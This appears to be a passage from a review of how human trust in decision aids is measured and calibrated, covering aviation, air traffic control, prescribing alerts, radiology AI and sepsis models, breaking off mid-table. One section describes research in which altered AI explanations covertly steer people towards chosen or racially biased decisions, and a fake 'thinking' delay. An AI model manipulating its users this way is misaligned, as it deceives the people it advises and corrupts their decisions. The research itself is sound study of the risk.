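A third approach is to ask people how much they trust the system and choose an explanation accordingly. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants answered 30 questions with AI advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Some answered school science questions, and others, recruited online as medical doctors, diagnosed synthetic patients.

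The doctors' trust in the AI made a large difference to whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low and the person initially disagreed with the AI, the supporting explanations improved final accuracy by 10% to 19% compared with no explanation. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and reduced the doctors' accuracy.

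This is the best evidence that timing matters, because the same kind of explanation helped more when people saw it only at certain moments. The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had only 20 doctors. Earlier explanations can also affect who still has low trust later, so the low-trust moments in the different groups may not be comparable.

The system also does not compare trust with reliability. Its thresholds stay at 4 and 8 however accurate the AI is. Those thresholds suited these experiments, where the AI was right on 64% to 71% of questions. If the AI were right 99% of the time, a trust rating of 9 would be reasonable, and a list of reasons for doubt could lead people to reject good advice.

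Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's interactions with the AI instead of using ratings, but they could not identify moments of high or low trust accurately enough.

### Predicting which answer will pay off

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, estimate when the AI's answer is worth following, without considering the operator's attitude. They use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which choice works best given information about each case. Here that information includes the facts of the case, the AI's answer and the person's answer. The algorithm predicts the best answer and marks the others as ones not to trust.

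They evaluated the method on data from three earlier studies, which covered speed dating, the risk that released defendants would break their conditions, and diagnoses of bowel lesions by 21 endoscopists. They report rewards 10% to 38% higher. In the endoscopy data, each correct diagnosis earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, so the scores convert to accuracy:

| Who decides | Score out of 8,619 | Accuracy |
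|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 5,229 | 80% |
| Endoscopists with AI | 5,979 | 85% |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 87% |
| Best bandit algorithm | 7,858 | 96% |

No endoscopist saw the algorithm's recommendations, so the 96% is what they would have achieved by following every one. In practice, a doctor would first have to decide how far to trust the algorithm. The 96% also comes from the best of three algorithms. Another scored 4,380, worse than the endoscopists on their own, and a different algorithm performed best in each of the three datasets. The endoscopists made 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, so the algorithm may have partly learned to recognise specific lesions from its training data.

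The algorithm also received the correct answer immediately after each case. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that such feedback may be delayed, unreliable or missing in practice.

### Tracking the gap as people work

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, ran the loop during live conversations with a chatbot. Fifteen people worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. At each step, the system calculated

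trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

The human estimate depended mainly on whether the person accepted the answer, and less on their ratings. A hidden researcher recorded faults and improvements as evidence for the machine estimate, and could also change the prompts sent to the chatbot. In one legal session, the human estimate was 0.876 when a planted fault cut the machine estimate to 0.492. This gap of 0.384 counted as over-trust, as did any gap above 0.06 in the legal tasks.

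That participant's trust fell at the next step, but most people hardly reacted when the machine got worse. The human estimate did not change after 16 of 25 such declines. Some participants may have missed the fault, or noticed it and still found the answer good enough to use. The standard warning to check the output carefully also had little effect. The human estimate stayed the same in 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where that warning appeared alone.

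Explanations, the system's remedy for over-trust, were also a poor choice. Those that added background information usually raised people's trust, and they narrowed the gap between trust and the chatbot's score in only one of four cases of over-trust. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases, because it raised the score. Fixing the machine is better than persuading people to doubt it, provided that someone knows what to fix.

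The way trust was measured produced some of the over-trust and under-trust. The machine estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, while the human estimates started between 0.54 and 0.75, so every session began in "under-trust" before anyone had used the chatbot. The gap was large enough to require action in 103 of the 144 steps. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold because they carried the highest risk, yet they triggered the fewest interventions. Ding and colleagues conclude that a single number for the gap doesn't show where the disagreement came from, and that the next version should keep the evidence behind each estimate.

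### Could the same system win trust it does not deserve?

A system that can raise an operator's trust can do so whether or not the increase is justified. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that much the same method can serve either purpose. They trained a model to predict people's decisions from the facts of a case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact had counted. They then altered the explanations so that they made a chosen decision more likely but still appeared to support the AI's recommendation.

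When explanations were altered to steer people towards the answer most likely to be right, accuracy improved significantly in three of four tasks. People's decisions became less fair when the explanations steered them towards a biased answer. For example, the altered explanations pushed people towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as ordinary ones.

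Even the helpful explanations were false, since they no longer showed how the AI had reached its recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason tried a milder deception. When trust was low, they showed some people the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not make people less likely to reject good advice. A real 10-second pause for people with high trust did reduce over-reliance.

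Such a system may raise or lower a person's trust, depending on what its designer rewards. Suppose the leak detector is right about 80 of 100 readings. It can show Tom its verdict alone or with the raw readings.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and readings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts Tom accepts (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong verdicts Tom accepts (of 20) | 16 | 5 |
| Agreement with the detector | 92% | 77% |
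| Tom's accuracy | 80% | 87% |
| Time per reading | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |

A controller rewarded for agreement or speed would hide the readings, and one rewarded for accuracy would show them. Agreement is tempting to reward because software can count it immediately, while measuring accuracy requires someone to find out the truth. But even accuracy doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. The building search handled this better by penalizing people for the time lost to each kind of mistake.

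Li and Yin propose protecting the data used to train these behaviour models, ensuring that explanations are secure and benign, and teaching people how to interpret them. Their results suggest that teaching may not be enough, because participants did not notice anything unusual. A stricter rule would let the controller choose only among truthful displays, as the search robot did. The controller could still select facts that favour one side, but this would be harder if operators could open the full evidence whenever they wanted.

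### Tests with professionals

Professionals have tried some of these systems, but not in their ordinary work. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* diagnosed synthetic patients for $2 plus 10 cents per correct answer, and the researchers excluded people who scored near chance in case they had lied about their qualifications. Eight of the 15 people in the chatbot study had relevant experience, but the tasks used artificial data. The endoscopists did not use the algorithm and only supplied data for it.

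These systems would also get less information in real work. The doctors learned the correct diagnosis within moments and reported their trust 30 times in one sitting. On a ward, the diagnosis may remain uncertain for days, and by then the doctor's trust may have changed for reasons the system did not record.

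## What has been found in civil aviation?

Professional pilots have taken part in simulator experiments on trust since at least the 1990s. These experiments can show why people follow or ignore an aid. Radar data from ordinary days cover many more flights and include real danger, but they record only what pilots and controllers did.

### When to believe an icing aid

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the two problems require nearly opposite responses, so wrong advice can be worse than none. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the problem, and nine had a display that gave commands. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with a display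 did worse than those without one, especially if the display gave commands.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tried to help pilots tell good advice from bad. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only that the aid was 70% accurate overall. The other half saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence.

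The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors. They were also more likely to follow advice they should have rejected, particularly when busy.

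The gain McGuirl and Sarter found is one of the clearest in the field, and it did not come from more accurate advice. But they inferred trust from the pilots' compliance and estimates of accuracy instead of measuring it directly. The two groups also had different information. Suppose an aid diagnoses 100 cases of icing as either "wing" or "tail" and is right in 70. It is 90% confident in 60 cases and right in 54 of them, and 40% confident in the other 40 and right in 16.

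A pilot who knows only the 70% figure does best by following every diagnosis, and gets 70 right. A pilot who also sees the aid's confidence can follow it in the first 60 cases, getting 54 right, and assume the opposite in the other 40, getting 24 right, for a total of 78. Both pilots have trusted the aid as much as their information warranted. In Lee and See's terms, the display improves resolution.

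The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and all of them missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not demand extra attention. Price doubts this, because a test that everyone fails can't show whether one group had less attention to spare.

In Price's own experiment, people chose prescription drug plans with a decision aid, and none of several confidence displays improved trust or performance compared with no display. Choosing a drug plan is very different from landing an iced-up aircraft, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it is a reason to test a confidence display on the actual task before paying for one.

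### A fire that wasn't there

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without announcing it, for example by not carrying out a change of altitude. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. In another event, a message warned of an engine fire while the other indicators showed no sign of one. Every pilot eventually shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

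When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that one would expect in a fire but had not been there. Interviews can therefore mislead researchers about whether a crew checked its instruments, because a pilot can sincerely report having confirmed a warning and be wrong. These false memories may also explain why some people don't look for more evidence, since they think they already have it.

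Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. If so, an airline could not get the same benefit by reminding all its pilots of their responsibilities.

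The experiment measured errors, not trust. A pilot might shut down an engine because they fully believe the message, or because they half believe it and fear a fire more than flying on one engine. The questionnaire answers make the second explanation less convincing but do not rule it out.

### Do false alerts make controllers ignore real ones?

Air traffic controllers use a system that gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close. Many of these alerts are false, which could lead controllers to stop responding to real alerts or respond to them late, known as the "cry wolf" effect.

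Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in radar data on 495 real alerts. Overall, 45% were false, and the figure ranged from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly.

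If controllers everywhere responded to 95% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, they would respond to about 74 of every 100 alerts in a centre where 28 are false, and about 52 in a centre where 58 are false. A researcher who compared only these totals could wrongly conclude that controllers at the second centre had become careless, even though they respond to true alerts at the same rate.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also found that facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more cases where aircraft came too close to each other. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerting algorithm did not need substantial changes, although it could help more with conflicts that are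 hard to visualise.

This evidence is reassuring and comes from controllers handling real traffic, but it covers only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways that hid an effect. Controllers can also check an alert against the radar picture, which someone with only an alarm cannot do. The false-alert rate of 58% is also lower than that of many alarms. The result might be quite different at the gas plant, where eleven alerts in twelve are false.

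Other estimates for air traffic control are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centres were nuisances, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. The method suits their purpose but would be a poor test for a cry-wolf effect, since a true alert that a controller ignored could be counted as a nuisance.

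The most extreme false-alarm figures come from West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on 315 conflict alerts from one system over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, which is 99.4%, not the 99.9% given in the paper. The paper warns that such alarms could lead controllers to disregard the system and lose track of the traffic. That seems likely, but two real alerts are far too few to show whether controllers respond to real ones.

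### When pilots don't follow collision-avoidance instructions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last automated defence if a controller fails to separate two aircraft. It detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks possible, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend.

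Pilots are supposed to follow these instructions at once, but often don't. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports on a study of radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of pilots by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, and IATA, the airlines' trade association. What pilots reported in the survey looks very different from the radar results.

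| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Radar, when first assessed | 38% followed; 58% not followed or flown in the opposite direction |
| Radar, 12 seconds after the instruction | Almost a third not flown correctly |
| Survey of 3,800 pilots | 15% not followed; 6% opposite responses |

The radar and survey results probably differ partly because they define compliance differently. A pilot who climbs too slowly may be counted as non-compliant in the radar data but remember complying. The improvement at 12 seconds suggests that many pilots were slow rather than defiant. Mosier and colleagues' results are another reason to be careful with pilots' memories.

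The 38% is not necessarily a measure of distrust, because *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine why pilots failed to comply. In the survey, the main reason for not following an instruction, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. A pilot who generally trusts TCAS may still think their own eyes are better on a clear day.

Pilots who ignore these instructions will sometimes be right that there is no danger. In US radar data, about half of the instructions came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Still, ignoring them is a bad policy. If a needless climb costs $500 and a collision costs $500 million, the cost rule used for the gas plant means that pilots should follow any instruction with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being needed. A pilot looking out of the window would have to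 be extraordinarily sure there was no danger to justify ignoring one.

Looking out of the window can also mislead pilots. FlightGlobal reports that the international pilots' association warned crews not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the display. Another problem, which does not arise with a leak detector, is that the other aircraft's pilot may be following an instruction chosen on the assumption that both pilots would comply. A pilot who acts on their own judgement instead can undo the other's escape.

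Airbus offers two functions to deal with the problem. One prevents some unnecessary instructions in busy airspace. The other helps pilots carry out an instruction by using the autopilot or the flight director, which shows them how to steer. Either could raise compliance without improving trust calibration, and the second could do so without changing trust at all. That hardly matters for a manoeuvre that pilots should almost always make.

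### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on converging courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

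Germany's accident investigation bureau found that air traffic control had noticed the conflict too late, and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. It also found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air traffic company had tolerated having only one controller working during quiet periods of the night.

The investigators' findings can be explained without assuming that the crew trusted a person over a machine. A crew with complete faith in TCAS could have done the same if it thought the controller had the final word. The remedy was also a rule rather than a change of attitude. Under current IATA guidance, pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with one from air traffic control.

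*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* reports a survey in which 108 pilots described less dramatic conflicts between sources in the cockpit. The conflicts were most often about weather, typically between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified app. Most pilots trusted the certified source and acted on it, but they also did so because their training and the rules required it, and because it showed the more dangerous situation. Choosing the source that shows more danger is sensible when caution has few drawbacks.

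### Asiana 214: a throttle that wasn't holding the speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had unintentionally turned off automatic control of airspeed. After the pilot selected an unsuitable autopilot mode, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode that did not control speed. The aircraft became too slow and too low, and the crew began to abort the landing too late.

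The investigators said the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed probably resulted from expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. They also blamed the complexity of the automatic systems and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

The autothrottle was not generally unreliable, so pilots should not simply be told to trust it less. The crew needed what Lee and See call trust with high specificity, meaning they should have trusted the autothrottle to hold the speed in most modes but not in this one. But nobody measured the crew's trust before the crash. A pilot who had misunderstood the mode would have behaved the same way as a complacent one, and the investigators did find that the pilot misunderstood it.

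This is still a problem. In October 2026, the pilot Alex Fiorini told a safety meeting that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*. At San Francisco, the pilots' main difficulty was noticing that it had stopped helping.

### A co-pilot that watches the pilot's eyes

Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, propose automation that detects when the pilot has missed something. Their system, Air-Guardian, compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the image that most influence a neural network trained to fly the same aircraft. If the two are far apart, the network takes over.

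To make the comparison, Air-Guardian reduces the network's attention to a single point:

centre of attention = Σ*wx* / Σ*w*

Here *x* is the position of each pixel and *w* is how much it influences the network. Suppose that the network gives a weight of 3 to a waypoint at position 100 and a weight of 1 to a canyon wall at position 20. Its centre of attention is (300 + 20) / 4 = 80. If the pilot is looking at position 30 and the threshold is 40, the gap of 50 is enough for the network to take control. (The paper's equation has the inequality the other way round, which would hand over control when pilot and network agree. The text makes clear that this is a mistake.)

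When a network attends to two important things, the average can fall on an empty spot between them. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose attention tends to settle on the waypoint, which reduces this problem. They say other networks would need more than one measure.

Six people with no training in the task tested the system in a game, each flying 10 rounds through a simulated canyon with it and 10 without. Yin and colleagues explain that they used untrained people because the network was not better than a professional pilot. The collision rate fell from 46% without the system to 23% with it. This result is presumably the origin of the claim that Air-Guardian "reduced flight risk", which Forbes repeated in June 2026, according to MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*.

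The paper reports a p-value of 0.0004 for the difference. A standard comparison of 60 rounds with 60 rounds gives a value closer to 0.01, and even that treats rounds flown by the same person as independent. The reduction is probably real for these six people, but it is much less certain how well it would carry over to others.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The network had learned from two hours of expert flying, so it may just have been a better pilot than the volunteers, in which case taking over at random moments might have helped too. The experiment did not test random takeovers or the network flying alone. It measured collisions and a score for reaching waypoints, but not trust. The gain is therefore evidence that a more capable system can rescue a novice, but it does not show whether the pilots relied on the system appropriately.

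The pilots may not always have known when they were relying on the guardian. MIT News' *AI co-pilot enhances human precision* says that feedback suggested adding an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes control. After Asiana 214, such an indicator seems important, because pilots who don't know whether they or the automation are flying cannot have well-calibrated trust in either.

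### False alerts in the hangar

False alerts are also a problem for the people who maintain aircraft. Predictive maintenance systems search data from engines and other equipment for signs that a part will soon fail. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

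As at the gas plant, weaker evidence is enough to justify a cheaper response. Suppose an unexpected failure costs $100,000, an inspection costs $2,000 and replacing the part costs $40,000. By the same rule as before, an alert justifies an inspection if it has more than a 2% chance of being right, but it justifies replacing the part without inspection only if that chance is above about 29%. An engineer who inspects after every alert and rarely replaces anything may therefore be using the system correctly, even if they seem sceptical of it.

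It is also unusually hard for maintenance crews to learn how good the system is, because if they replace a part early, they may never find out whether it would have failed. An inspection that finds no damage doesn't prove the part was sound, since the fault may be too small to see. Airlines that want their engineers' trust to match the system's reliability would have to test the removed parts and tell the engineers the results.

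### What regulators ask for

Regulators have begun to write some of these lessons into guidance on AI. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with one as a team, and sets out human-factors objectives for both. It also covers explanations for the user and monitoring whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

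The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that people should treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it as if it were human, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The European talk of "teaming" is slightly at odds with this advice. A simulator experiment could test which wording leads pilots to rely on a system more appropriately.

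## What has been found in healthcare?

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Doctors and pharmacists who re-examined the cases judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate does not necessarily mean that prescribers trust the alerts too little. Prescribers often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without harm.

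An overall override rate therefore reveals little about calibration. One of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, broke down outpatient alerts by type (the last column follows from the other two):

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
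| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often, although reviewers thought nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. In Lee and See's terms, the prescribers' trust had low functional specificity, at least for these two kinds of alert.

Whether an override is judged appropriate depends on who is judging and on what the software flags. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but the share of drug interaction overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% between studies. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, reviewers judged 68% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. The sample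 came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the results may not apply to other prescribers.

Reviewers also assessed only the overrides, not the alerts that prescribers accepted. Prescribers in that study accepted 40 of every 100 alerts. If the sampled overrides were typical, they were right to override 41 of the other 60 and wrong to override 19. If all 40 acceptances were correct, prescribers acted on 40 of the 59 alerts that mattered, or 68%. If half of the acceptances were needless, they acted on only 20 of 39, and some patients lost a useful drug because of a false alarm.

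Inappropriate overrides of prescribing alerts seem to harm patients. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for harm, and all five linked these overrides to more adverse drug events. They mainly suggest revising the kinds of alert that prescribers are usually right to ignore. This would make the alerts more reliable, which would justify any rise in compliance.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

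Radiologists can under-use an AI even when it is good. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, the researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

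They compared accuracy using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition receives a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, did.

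The radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's predictions. This helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and did harm when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone reads the image, and a hazy patch leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1. The AI, using the same patch, also gives 3 to 1. If neither has picked up anything else, the odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent would multiply the odds and get 9 to 1, or 90%.

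Giving the AI too little weight could not have produced this result by itself. In the study's model, a radiologist who makes only that mistake still benefits from the AI, while double counting can make the AI's information harmful. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only one of the two errors. The participants also already had a fairly good opinion of the AI. They had studied its accuracy figures and 50 example cases beforehand, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards.

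Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly. A later analysis of the same data, described in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, found that the AI helped some radiologists and hurt others. One of its senior authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, wants hospitals to personalise AI assistance. But neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit, so a hospital would probably have to test each radiologist with and without the AI, which may be laborious.

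Radiologists may come to accept an AI more as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*). The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

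Agreement alone can't show whether the radiologists' trust in the AI became better calibrated. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, but they may also have had less time to question its reports, since each was reading almost twice as many scans a month. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a coarse measure of whether radiologists rejected the right reports.

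### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of death. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff of possible sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

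Different definitions of sepsis explain part of the gap between these figures and Epic's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which do not show precisely whether or when a patient had it.

Timing also matters to clinicians, because an alert is of little use if they already suspect the problem. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but the figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy came from data that reflected clinicians' existing suspicions.

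The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, did much better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives results from five hospitals, where TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. The version in the paper waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, as clinicians had requested, which meant fewer false alarms but less early warning.

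| | Epic, first version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 33% | 82% |
| Alerts that were real | About 12% of flagged stays | 38% of the alerts clinicians evaluated |
| Staff response | 13% acknowledged at one health system in 2023 | 89% evaluated |

Clinicians mostly ignored the poor system and mostly responded to the better one, as one would expect if their trust roughly followed reliability. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and definitions differ. In the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Albert Wu, who co-authored the main TREWS study, says that earlier systems undermined confidence by guessing wrong much more often than right. By the clinicians' own count, most TREWS alerts were also false, but as at the gas plant, checking alerts that are mostly false can still be worthwhile.

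### Did trust save the patients?

The main TREWS study, by Adams and colleagues (2022), also compared patients by how quickly staff responded. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This does not necessarily mean that clinicians saved lives by trusting the system.

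The researchers describe the link as an association, because slow responses may be a sign of an overwhelmed team whose patients would do worse anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on calm shifts, where 10% die, and another 1,000 on overloaded shifts, where 20% die. Staff promptly confirm alerts for 650 patients on the calm shifts and 350 on the overloaded ones, and promptness has no effect on survival. The death rate would still be lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly, at 13.5% compared with 16.5% for the rest.

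| Deaths | Confirmed promptly | Confirmed late |
|---|---|---|
| Calm shifts | 65 of 650 | 35 of 350 |
| Overloaded shifts | 70 of 350 | 130 of 650 |
| All patients | 135 of 1,000 | 165 of 1,000 |

Mortality was 18% lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed promptly, although prompt confirmation did not itself save any patients. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were and how they presented, but adjusting for everything that slows down a ward is hard.

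Even if prompt confirmation saves lives, clinicians may be prompt for reasons other than trust. Hospital policy may require a quick answer, and a doctor who doubts an alert may go straight to the bedside to check.

Randomised trials deal with the first problem because they assign patients to alerts at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which a warning flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5). In a Thai hospital, alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies that linked emergency-department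 sepsis alerts to 19% lower mortality.

These results are good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, and some evidence that they save lives. They do not establish what role trust plays. A hospital could test this by giving every ward the same alerts but telling only the staff on randomly chosen wards how often the alerts had been correct on their ward.

### A better model, still mostly false alarms

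Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at all four. It also did fairly well when they counted only warnings that came before clinicians had ordered tests or antibiotics for sepsis, where the first version had been especially weak.

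Most of the alerts are still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Trust in a sepsis prediction model does not transfer well between hospitals, so a nurse who changes hospitals may have to relearn how much to trust its alerts. One site needed a threshold score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and another needed 37. Sepsis was rarer at the hospital where the model discriminated best, with an AUC of 0.92, so a smaller share of alerts were real there than at a hospital where the AUC was 0.85. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs for the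 model's first version from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Over-trust is easier to demonstrate in an experiment, because researchers can plant errors and see who follows them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each image was. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

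| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
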